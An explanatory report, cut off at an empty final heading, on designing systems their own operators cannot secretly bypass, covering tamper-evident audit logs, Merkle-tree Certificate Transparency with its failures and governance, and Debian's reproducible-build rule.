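# Rule-enforcement systems that their own operators cannot secretly bypass

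## What it means to bind an operator

Most software that enforces rules enforces them on its users. A bank's system, for example, refuses a payment when the account is empty. The people who run such a system can usually switch its checks off, because they hold the passwords and install the updates. Anyone with that access is the system's operator, whether staff, management or someone using their credentials. Self-binding means designing a system so that its operator cannot break its rules, or cannot do so unnoticed. Engineers have tried it with website certificates, software releases, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud servers, and there are now proposals to do the same for AI agents and AI chips.

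The audit log is the ordinary example. A company's servers record every privileged action, such as a login, a changed setting or a deleted database, in a file that somebody can use to check on the administrators. But the administrators run the server that holds the file, so one of them can delete a database and then delete the record of it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes more generally that people with privileged access who are being audited may block the auditing or modify the records.

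US prosecutors described nearly that sequence in the case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who worked for a Washington company that hosted data for federal agencies. The company fired both of them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information and destroyed evidence, according to the Justice Department's May 2026 press release *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The indictment, as summarised in the department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, alleges that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs about one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted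 Sohaib the next month.

### Four kinds of operator

To bind an operator, a designer has to treat the operator as a possible adversary, whether or not there is any reason for suspicion. The designer has to ask what someone in that position could do, which depends a good deal on who the operator is.

A rogue employee has real access and uses it against the employer's wishes. The Akhters did this before their employer fired them. According to the Justice Department, on 1 February 2025 Sohaib Akhter queried an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission database and gave his brother the password of a person who had filed a complaint there. He already had access because his employer maintained the complaints portal.

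The organisation's leadership can do more, and with less effort. Executives can instruct staff, rewrite the policy, or replace a reviewer who refuses. Their breach of a rule may look like an ordinary management decision to others in the company, and the employee who carries it out may not know the rule exists.

An operator under government order may not want to break the rule at all. A court or an agency can compel it to use whatever access it has, sometimes with a duty of silence attached. This gives a company a reason to bind itself: it cannot hand over data that it has no means of reading. (The government can still order it to build the means, so the protection is only as good as the difficulty of changing the design.)

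The system cannot tell an outsider with stolen credentials apart from a member of staff. NIST's control on logging privileged actions, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers both authorised users who misuse their powers, on purpose or by accident, and outsiders who have taken over an account.

A control that stops one threat may do nothing about another. Suppose the company requires two people to approve any deletion from the audit log. A rogue employee then needs an accomplice, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. A thief needs two sets of credentials, which helps unless a single intrusion yields both. The rule barely constrains the company's leadership, which appoints both approvers. It also doesn't stop a government order, because the company receives the order and tells both approvers to approve.

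Suppose the company instead sends a short fingerprint of the log to several outside organisations every night. Anyone with the right access can still delete entries, but the leadership can no longer secretly delete entries more than a day old, because the altered log will not match the fingerprints that outsiders already hold. A deletion under government order would also be detectable, though outsiders could not tell from the mismatch who gave the order. The scheme does little to deter a thief who expects to be gone by the time the deletion is discovered.

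### Preventing, exposing and deterring

The two-person rule is meant to prevent violations, while the nightly fingerprint only exposes them. Engineers call a system tamper-proof if nobody can make the forbidden change, and tamper-evident if somebody can make it but will leave a detectable trace.

Preventive controls usually cover less than they appear to. NIST recommends writing audit records to media that physically accept data only once, such as recordable optical discs, so that nobody can edit a record afterwards. But NIST notes that this does not protect the creation of a record before the system writes it to the disc. Another control in the same catalogue lets authorised staff change what the system logs, for sensible reasons such as saving storage. An administrator could turn logging off for ten minutes, and the disc would contain only authentic entries but no record of what happened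 during that time.

Exposure has a different weakness, because it comes only after the violation. A flawless record of the Akhters' deletions would not have saved any of the databases. Tamper-evidence suits cases where somebody can undo or punish the violation and the operator will still be around to answer for it. It also requires that someone other than the suspected administrator receive the alarms and look into them.

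The remaining approach is to penalise violations, through prison, dismissal, lost customers or forfeited money. Both Akhters had already pleaded guilty, in 2015, to conspiring to access computers without authorisation. According to the Justice Department, Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months and Sohaib to two years. These sentences did not deter them a decade later. One case proves little, since people deterred by the threat of prison never appear in court records, but it shows why a designer would not want to rely on punishment alone. Deterrence also depends on the violation being exposed and on somebody having power over the offender. An employer has that power over an employee, but for a company's leadership it has to come from outside, from a regulator, a court or customers who can leave.

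### Hashes, signatures, quorums and attestation

Nearly all self-binding designs combine the same few techniques.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length and produces a string of fixed length. The calculation is quick to do and impractical to reverse, and a tiny change in the input gives an entirely different output. Under one older hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a string that begins b89c551c; change "dog" to "cog" and it begins 60983bb8. To protect a log, a system can include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every link after it. (Public logs often use a branching version of this, the Merkle tree.)

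A chain of hashes does not bind an administrator on its own, because someone who controls the whole file can change an old entry and recompute every later hash, leaving the chain consistent. A copy of one of the replaced hashes, kept beyond the administrator's reach, exposes the change. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design for smart devices in which a culprit who wants to hide an alteration has to make the false logs produce the same value that another machine has already published. Devices that dealt with the culprit's device also keep receipts, which stay valid even if somebody deletes all the logs.

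A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The holder uses that key to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature lets the recipient detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer, and it can serve as evidence to a third party because the signer cannot easily disown it later. This assumes that the secret key stays secret. An administrator who can read the log's signing key can rewrite the log and sign the false version.

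*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) offers a partial answer. The logging system and an auditor share a secret at the start. For each new entry, the system computes a short integrity tag from the secret, the entry and the previous tag, and immediately overwrites the secret with its successor. An attacker who takes full control of the machine finds only the current secret, which cannot be used to forge tags for the earlier entries that recorded the break-in. The system must also keep old tags out of readable storage, or the attacker could restore one and delete every entry after it.

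The log's design assumes that an attacker could not read the machine's protected memory before taking control. This is reasonable for an intruder but not for an operator, who had full control on the first day and could have copied the first secret. All the later secrets can be derived from that one, because the auditor has to be able to work them out too. A log that reveals tampering by intruders can therefore offer very little protection against its own operator.

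A quorum, or k-of-n rule, requires at least k of n named parties to approve an action before it takes effect. Two-person control is the smallest useful version. SPARTA's *Protection of Audit Information*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft and defences against them, includes a two-person rule under which two authorised people must be present for all access to systems that can send commands to a spacecraft, and for every action on them. Whether a quorum binds an organisation, and not just its individual employees, depends on who the n people are and who can replace them.

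Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. A program's own report is not enough, because an altered program could report that it was unaltered. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes how a computer can do attestation in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, typically by hashing it, and only then lets it run. That program measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The machine signs the measurements with a protected key and sends them to a verifier, who compares them with the values expected for approved software. The paper notes that in many uses the device's owner must not be able to extract the key, since the owner could then forge the statement, so the design for these uses treats the operator as an adversary.

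Attestation identifies the software a machine runs but does not establish whether that software is any good. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that passes attestation is in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

### What every design leaves to trust

Each of these techniques moves trust from the operator to something else, and none of them gets rid of it.

Attestation moves the need for trust to the hardware maker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the process that puts signing keys into chips can forge the evidence. The manufacturer can encrypt the keys on their way through the factory, but that takes further keys, which must also have been installed securely, a problem they call recursive. In practice, manufacturers stop the regress with physical security, at its simplest a building with locked doors and limited access. The chip also has to resist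 an owner who may open it up or disturb its power supply, and chips with trusted execution environments (processor features meant to keep code and data hidden from whoever controls the machine) vary in how well they do this.

Most systems have an update key. Whoever can sign an update can replace the software that enforces the rules with software that does not. Designers could leave the key out, but then nobody could fix a bug in the enforcement. An update key is one kind of override path, a route by which somebody can change or suspend the rules. Votes and emergency procedures are others. NIST does not expect organisations to require two approvers when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. Many companies have break-glass access for such emergencies, a procedure that skips normal approval and leaves a record for later review. A system with a narrow, visible override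 path may bind its operator better than one whose designers say it has none, because people under pressure tend to improvise a way around the rules, and an improvised route is less likely to leave a record.

Whoever does the checking needs some independence from the operator. NIST wants independent assessors to be free of conflicts of interest and not to assess their own work. But it also lets an organisation draw assessors from its own staff, and lets the organisation's authorising officials decide how independent they must be. That may be enough to catch a rogue employee, but it is weak against the leadership, which can choose a friendlier assessor next year.

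The mathematics behind such a system can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had found, in about 60 hours, an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next morning, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). A system meant to last therefore needs a way to replace its algorithms, and whoever controls the replacement has another way to override the system.

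### Five questions

How firmly a system binds its operator depends on the answers to five questions. The audit log provides a first example of such answers.

1. What is the rule? "Nobody may delete an entry" is a rule that a machine can check. "Administrators must behave responsibly" is not. The exact wording matters, since a ban on deleting entries does not forbid switching the log off.
2. Who can change it? This covers the formal procedure and every other override path, including the update key and the power to appoint the people who approve changes.
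3. Who outside can see a breach? If only the company's own staff can compare the log with its fingerprints, the leadership can tell them to stop.
4. What happens in an emergency? Somebody will sooner or later have a good reason to break the rule. The design may provide a recorded way of doing so, or it may leave the operator to invent one on the day.
5. What happens if the keys are lost? When approval takes five signatures and only four signers can still find their keys, the rule binds everyone, including people with an honest need to act. Designers often keep a spare key against that day, and then somebody has to guard the spare.

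## Public logs of website certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a working web system that uses audit logs whose fingerprints outsiders hold. It addresses a weakness in how browsers recognise websites. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file and is supposed to check that whoever requests it controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems carry lists of trusted CAs. Any CA on these lists can sign for any domain, so one careless or compromised CA endangers every site, including those that have never dealt with it.

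In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued at least 531 false certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and others. According to the lecture slides in Stanford's *Certificate Transparency*, more than 300,000 IP addresses in Iran were exposed to interception, over a period that may have exceeded a month. The attack was discovered because Google had built into Chrome a list of the keys to expect for certain sites. Owners of ordinary sites had no such protection and no way to learn which certificates DigiNotar had signed for their sites. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to developers of transparency logs, still asks what would have happened if the attacker had been stealthier.

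### How a certificate gets into the logs

In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed that certificate authorities (CAs) publish their certificates in public logs and that browsers refuse any certificate that nobody had logged. The operator of such a transparency log cannot alter or remove past entries without detection by those who check. The logs do not stop a CA from signing a false certificate, but they are meant to stop it from secretly signing one that browsers will accept.

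Before issuing a certificate, the CA signs a precertificate, which contains the same details plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs. Laurie and colleagues treat that signature as binding, so a CA cannot excuse a false precertificate as a draft. To keep out spam, each log checks that the chain of signatures leads back to a CA it accepts. It then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, for example 24 hours.

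The CA copies the SCTs into the finished certificate and gives it to the site's owner. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the log operators' signatures and shows an error page if too few of the SCTs come from logs it recognises. The browser does not contact the logs, so the check adds no delay. Meanwhile, each log adds the new entry and signs an updated summary of everything it holds.

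In the last step, domain owners, or monitoring services acting for them, download the new log entries and look for certificates the owners did not order. An owner who finds one can ask the CA to revoke it and can report the CA to the browser makers. A log cannot do this check itself because only the owner knows which certificates are genuine.

A CA may still issue unlogged certificates. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* does not count this as a violation, but Chrome rejects the certificates. Some customers request them because they want to keep their domain names out of public view and do not need a browser to accept the certificates, according to *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), a post on agwa.name by Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring company.

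### Proving that an entry is there

The SCT is only a promise, so somebody has to check whether the operator kept it. Downloading the entire log would settle the matter, but a log may hold a billion certificates. The Merkle tree, the branching chain of hashes that many public logs use, makes the check cheap. Here is one with eight entries:

```
                    root
               /            \
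           ABCD              EFGH
          /    \            /    \
        AB      CD        EF      GH
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Each letter in the bottom row is the hash of one certificate. AB is the hash of A and B joined together, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD joined together, and so on up to the root. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries.

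Suppose an auditor wants proof that the log contains the fourth certificate. The operator sends the hashes C, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes the certificate to get D, then hashes together C and D to get CD, AB and CD to get ABCD, and ABCD and EFGH to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the certificate is in the tree. An operator who had left it out would have to find other inputs that hash to the same value, which is computationally infeasible.

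Each hash is 32 bytes, so this proof takes 96 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, the proof has 30 hashes and takes 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends ABCD, EF and GH. The auditor hashes ABCD with EF, which should give the old root. The auditor then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries have not changed, because both calculations used the same ABCD and EF. If the operator had swapped the third certificate, no value of ABCD would produce both roots. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, the proof for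 a log of 2³⁰ entries never exceeds 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. The auditor has to remember only the last root.

### Two versions of the same log

Neither proof rules out a split view, in which a log's operator shows different versions of the log to different people. For example, an operator working with a CA that has signed a false certificate for a bank could keep two trees with the same earlier entries. The operator would show the victim a tree that includes the false certificate and show everyone else, including the bank, a tree that omits it. The victim can get a valid inclusion proof, and consistency proofs work within each tree because entries have only been added to it. The fraud is detectable only by comparing the two signed roots and finding that no consistency proof connects them. The operator's signatures on both roots are then evidence of misconduct that anyone can check.

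Laurie and colleagues expected the people and programs that check logs to compare the latest roots they had seen, a process called "gossip", but left the method to a later document. Gossip also fails in the most important case, when an attacker controls the victim's connection and the victim has nobody honest to compare with. Dahlberg's example is the iPhone in the FBI's dispute with Apple over the San Bernardino case. The phone was isolated, so it could not have gossiped with anyone.

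In practice an attacker may not need a second tree. Browsers check for an SCT, which is the log's signed promise to include a certificate, but don't check that the log kept the promise. A log operator could therefore sign an SCT and never log the certificate. Chrome looks for this by auditing a sample of connections. Asking a log about a particular certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting, so by default Chrome sends Google a query that matches several certificates. It uploads the certificate and the site's name only if Google should know the certificate but does not. In Wang's (2022) thread, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team explained that users who turn off Chrome's Safe Browsing protections get no audits.

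In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), the Chrome team replied that the audit rate was one connection in 10,000 and that it expected most users to make few audits or none. The audits have caught SCTs for certificates that a log had failed to add on time. But DeBlasio wrote that the audits are not effective against a targeted attack, and would not be unless the rate rose by several orders of magnitude. Privacy concerns make the rate hard to raise. Lehmkuhl pointed out that most page loads go to popular sites, so a query meant to hide one site among many may in effect narrow it down to two.

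A more promising answer is to use witnesses, independent parties that check that a log only grows and countersign its current state. A witness remembers the last root it signed for each log and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next, but it does not read the entries. A device that has the witnesses' public keys can check their signatures without contacting anyone, so the method also protects people whose connection an attacker controls.

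One honest witness is enough to show that the log it sees is append-only, but ruling out a split view takes signatures from a majority of witnesses. If a browser required signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting roots would need 16 signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If 7 signatures were enough, the operator could show one version to 7 honest witnesses and another to 7 others.

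Witnessing is still mostly at the testing stage in 2026, and Chrome's policy does not require it for certificates. As of April, Google ran witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the home page of a small log operator, lists a testing witness and a staging witness but gives no launch date for the production one. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world hold fifteen dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses. One team at Google is responsible for all fifteen, so they are weak protection against Google itself.

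### How logs have failed

Dahlberg's 2023 doctoral thesis collected past incidents at CT logs, including split views, certificates logged late and a possible theft of a signing key. The failures with detailed public accounts look like accidents.

In June 2021 a single bit flipped in the Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The damaged hash went into the tree, and DigiCert, the CA that ran the log, signed the resulting root. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how Ayer's monitor downloaded more than 65 million entries and computed a root that did not match the signed one. Ayer then flipped the bits of one entry's hash one at a time until the result fitted the tree. DigiCert could not repair the log. Changing the entry to match the bad hash would have required breaking the hash function, and signing a corrected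 root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like a split view.

DigiCert lost another log, Nessie 2025, to an overloaded database. The company had set the database's disks to handle 10,000 read and write operations a second, but the load required at least 20,000. In late March 2025 engineers found that the log had accepted entries but still not added them to the tree several days later. Two other DigiCert logs missed their deadlines that month. Google had emailed DigiCert on 17 March about missed deadlines, and the operations team replied internally the next day that it saw no major problem. Automatic alerts about Nessie went off for days before anyone acted on them. In the thread that Blevins (2025) began, *DigiCert working to address log issues*, the company blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership. Chrome retired the log at DigiCert's suggestion.

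Newer "static" logs should be easier to run. An older log answers each request from a live database, while a static log publishes its tree as fixed files that are easy to copy and cache. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that the first static log costs about $10,000 a year. By December 2025, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 were static. Static logs have their own bugs. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that IPng Networks' Halloumi 2026h2 log included wrong data in two entries of its tree, and that the company retired it within weeks of launch.

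Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had a similar start with its static logs. In July 2025, about 18 hours after the company applied to have Chrome and Apple recognise one of them, two storage errors in a row left that log with missing files. Cloudflare's own monitor recorded the fault but raised no alert. Ayer noticed it from outside the company, as DeBlasio acknowledged in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, a thread Valenta (2025) started. Cloudflare withdrew its applications, fixed the bug and applied again, but Chrome later rejected the logs because they were intermittently unavailable, according to a reply to Vasily (2026) in *Static CT Logs*.

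### Why browsers want more than one log

Outsiders cannot tell whether a log operator broke the rules by accident or on purpose, so Google treats every serious violation as possibly deliberate and retires the log. Chrome then stops relying on that log for new signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). It still gives some weight to the SCTs embedded in existing certificates, because otherwise a single flipped bit in a log could take many websites offline.

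Chrome currently requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to have SCTs from two different logs, and a longer-lived one to have SCTs from three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. At least one log must be in good standing when the browser checks; the others may have retired, provided they issued their SCTs before then. The failure of a single log therefore doesn't invalidate any certificates. Because the SCTs must come from at least two operators, a CA that wanted to hide a false certificate from the public would ordinarily need two operators to cooperate.

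A stolen key weakens that second protection. After one log's key was compromised in 2020, the browser makers retired the log but did not reject its SCTs outright, although whoever held the key could forge backdated ones. agwa.name defends the choice, arguing that the rule requiring several SCTs exists mainly to make CAs plan for log failures. The forger would still need a genuine SCT from a live log, and the false certificate would become public if that log's operator were honest. The protection would then depend on one operator instead of the usual two.

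Relying on logs also creates an availability risk. Before CT, a CA could issue certificates on its own, but now it must first collect SCTs from the logs. Ristić worries about the effects of a wider outage or a deliberate attack on them. As of September 2025, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo ran the logs that recorded most of the world's certificates.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

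Public logs help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up domain names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission and submitted them to public logs. Nobody at Cloudflare noticed until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

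Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why the company did not notice the certificates sooner. Cloudflare runs CT logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, but its own system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even if it had, the company issues too many certificates for its staff to have reviewed them all, and it lacked good filters. Because the alerts were noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains. Outsiders sent two reports through its bug-reporting programme in early September, but staff misjudged both. The team finally learned of the problem from Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) or from a similar message on a public mailing list at about the same time.

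Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing, typed the wrong addresses, and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were destroyed, but found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to intercept traffic. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla had never trusted Fina by default. Microsoft did, and moved to block the certificates within a day of hearing about them. Once people began looking, they found more faulty Fina certificates within about a day, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle.

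Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Browsers require SCTs, but most programs that look up domain names over encrypted connections do not. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, many of those programs would have accepted them anyway, provided they trusted Fina.

### Checking the services that do the checking

Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service to read the logs, and such a service can miss certificates. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Sun, Lin and colleagues ran the same searches on six services and compared the results. Over a 52-day trial and some follow-up experiments, they covered 8.26 million certificates for about 6,000 domains and found 14 potential flaws in the services. One service treated capital and small letters as different, though browsers do not, so an attacker could have hidden a false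 certificate for Facebook from it by writing the domain name in mixed case.

The trial ran from January to March 2020, so its findings describe old versions of these services. Monitors' workload has since grown. Sun and colleagues cite about 6 million new log records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022. In 2025 Ayer's company needed a 51-terabyte database to hold the contents of every log. From March 2029, certificates may last at most 47 days, and Ristić expects their number to at least double by then. For small sites, Dahlberg and colleagues have written a monitor called silentct, which is meant to reduce the noise that Cloudflare failed to handle.

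A redesign of certificates themselves might help more. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are large. One standard scheme takes 2,420 bytes, while today's common one takes 64. Chrome's developers therefore want to replace ordinary certificates with Merkle Tree Certificates. The CA enters each certificate in its own log and then signs the log's root, so one signature may cover millions of certificates. The website presents mainly an inclusion proof, so the browser cannot accept a certificate that the CA has not logged. Other parties keep identical copies of the log, so a monitor needs to download each entry only once. According to DeBlasio's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), this could cut the number of entries across all logs by a factor of up to 28. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this kind for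 early 2027.

### Who binds the browser makers?

CT uses logs to constrain the CAs, and proofs and audits to constrain the log operators. But the browser makers decide which logs count, and no log records what they do. Google publishes the list of logs that Chrome, Firefox and Edge use, while Apple keeps its own. Google also runs logs, audits everyone's logs through Chrome, and writes much of the software that logs and witnesses use. Until April 2022, Chrome required every certificate to have an SCT from one of Google's own logs. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the current rule, which instead requires SCTs from two different log operators.

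A browser maker that wanted to help an attacker, or was ordered to, could do so without corrupting a log. It could send the victim a version of the browser that skips the log check, or add a log run by a cooperating operator to the victim's list of accepted logs. The false certificate might then never appear in public. Detecting this would require a public record of the browser software itself. Some software projects now keep such records for their releases.

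Chrome's check also has several official exceptions. It turns itself off if the browser has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, because an outdated browser would not recognise new logs and would reject legitimate sites. Someone who can block updates for ten weeks can therefore disable the check. Company administrators can switch it off for certain certificates, and it does not apply to certificates from a CA that the device's owner has added by hand.

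There are reasonable arguments for letting browser makers keep control of their lists of trusted logs. A browser maker already controls the program that displays the page and receives the password, so taking away its control of the list would protect users from very little. Failing logs also have to be dropped quickly. In the Nessie case, Chrome's team agreed to retire the log on the same day that DigiCert reported missing entries, and a committee of browser makers, CAs and site owners would probably be slower. Chrome does much of this work on public mailing lists, where outsiders such as Ayer can point out problems with a log and be heard. And because most sites want to work in every browser, CAs have to satisfy both Google and Apple, so neither company can lower the standard for the other's users.

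The arguments against it mostly concern the people who depend on the lists and cannot leave. Gable (2023), in *at least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement*, imagined a CA that picks two logs at random from eight, which gives 28 possible pairs. If a browser maker retires two of those logs, about one in 28 of the CA's certificates stops working, through no fault of the CA or the website. Mistakes can also affect many parties. In 2025 Chrome's team set a timer to 70 days instead of 30, which delayed recognition of two new Google logs. At about the same time, two DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why because Apple has no public tracker for such issues. Sixteen CAs issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, although the CAs were mostly to blame because they had ignored the published lists or copied SCTs incorrectly.

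Google's several roles are harder to defend than its control of the list, because it runs logs and also judges its competitors' logs. Outsiders have only its word that it would retire its own logs as readily as a competitor's. The usual argument that users already trust the browser maker is about their safety, not fairness to other log operators. Organisations that do not make a browser could fairly easily run the audits and the witnesses.

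With Merkle Tree Certificates, somebody again has to decide whose signatures a certificate needs besides the CA's. DeBlasio listed several options. One would require signatures from two independent organisations that hold copies of the CA's log, much like today's rule. Another would require only Chrome's own signature. This would make certificates smallest, saving a few thousand bytes per connection, but it would leave no role for independent copies and so remove one of the few outside checks on Google.

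## Software that outsiders can rebuild and check

A browser maker could send one user a browser that skips the certificate check, and publishing the browser's source code would not expose it. A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the processor runs and that people can read only with great effort. Most users download the binary ready-made, and whoever controls the machine that compiles it can add something that appears nowhere in the source.

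In 2020, attackers tampered with the build process at SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. Their malware on the company's build server replaced one source file with an altered copy during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it to as many as 18,000 customers as a routine update. The company's own staff could have done the same with much less effort. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the attack as a reason for Python's public package index to support reproducible builds.

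*Reproducible Builds, a very brief summary of the last 12 years* (Levsen, 2025) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy of the binary. With a reproducible build, an outsider who distrusts the published binary can make another one and compare the two.

### Getting the same file twice

The work starts with fixing the inputs, because two versions of a compiler will usually produce different machine code from the same source. Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, assembles an operating system from tens of thousands of separately written packages. When one of its build machines compiles a package, it also writes a small "buildinfo" file that lists the version of every tool installed at the time. Someone who wants to repeat the build months later reads the list and fetches the same old versions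 from an archive of past packages. (Debian's archive was broken from 2019 until 2024, which helps explain why its rebuilding service started so late.)

The developers then have to remove whatever depends on when and where the build took place. Levsen's slides list timestamps as by far the most common cause of differences, followed by build paths, such as a developer's home folder name copied into the binary. A single timestamp is enough to change the hash. For example, a toy "program" might consist of three numbers: the minute it was built, then 72 and 105, the codes for the letters of "Hi". A toy hash takes each number in turn, adds it to the running total, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits.

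```
minute 14:   14² → 0196    (196 + 72)² → 1824    (1824 + 105)² → 1041
minute 15:   15² → 0225    (225 + 72)² → 8209    (8209 + 105)² → 2596
```

The two programs do the same thing, but their hashes are 1041 and 2596, and an outsider who sees only the hashes cannot tell whether they differ because of build time or sabotage. The usual fix is to set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which tells build tools to write the date of the last source change instead of the current time. If that change came at minute 40, both builds have the hash 4721.

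Next, somebody else repeats the build on different hardware. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists what may differ between the two machines, including the clock, the processor, the amount of memory, the kernel version and the order in which the disk returns files. The package has to come out the same despite these differences.

The last step is to compare the hashes of the two builds. If they match, an attacker who tampered with the build must have tampered with both machines in the same way. If they don't, a tool called diffoscope unpacks the two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Most mismatches come from another stray date. This is a practical reason to get the share of reproducible packages close to 100%, since nobody will investigate one suspicious mismatch among thousands of harmless ones.

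### Debian's rule

In September 2013 a Debian developer could reproduce 24% of 5,240 packages, according to Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work across distributions. By November 2014 the share was 61.4% of a much larger set. Both figures come from stress tests that built each package twice under deliberately different conditions. The same kind of test now succeeds for 95.4% of packages in Debian's next release, code-named forky.

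A stress test shows that a package could be reproduced, but it doesn't check the file that users download. Debian's newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds the published files themselves. When it was about a month old, it could reproduce fewer than 30% of them, according to the summary of a talk by Levsen (2024), in *Reproducible Builds*. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that by May 2026 the service had reproduced 97.2% of forky's packages compiled for ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages failing, and 98.3% of its packages that run on any processor, with 419 failing.

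Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced on 10 May that Debian must ship reproducible packages. New versions of Debian packages arrive in a collection called unstable, then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. On 9 May, the software that controls this move began blocking any new package that the rebuilding service could not reproduce, and any existing package that used to be reproducible but no longer was.

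The current rule is narrower than the principle, because packages that were never reproducible may stay and the release team does not yet treat a failure to reproduce as serious enough to delay a release. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers who could not fix a package to file a bug asking for an exception. The release team can also exempt groups of packages or ignore the results for a given type of processor. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical", and has suggested zero exceptions as a goal for the release after forky. For now, the release team can suspend the rule whenever it likes, though requests for exceptions go through a public bug tracker.

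Urgent security fixes for the current stable release do not pass through testing first. In May, the rebuilding service could reproduce only about 83% of the packages in the security collection. The collection is small, with 15 failing sources for PC processors, so a few packages can change the percentage substantially. Still, an attacker inside the project would find this route attractive, because users install security updates quickly and the new rule does not cover them.

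Few other collections of software come close to Debian's figures. Dietrich and colleagues examined 12,180 popular releases from Python's package index, in a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When a program discounted differences it classed as harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source matched, but users then have to trust the program to class differences correctly. Docker images bundle an application with everything it needs to run. Solarin found that only 2.7% of the images that could be built were reproducible without changes to the build setup (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

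Software can also stop being reproducible over time. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those builds were identical to the originals. That leaves more than a fifth of the versions that outsiders can no longer verify. Missing components caused most of the failures.

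### Who rebuilds, and who refuses

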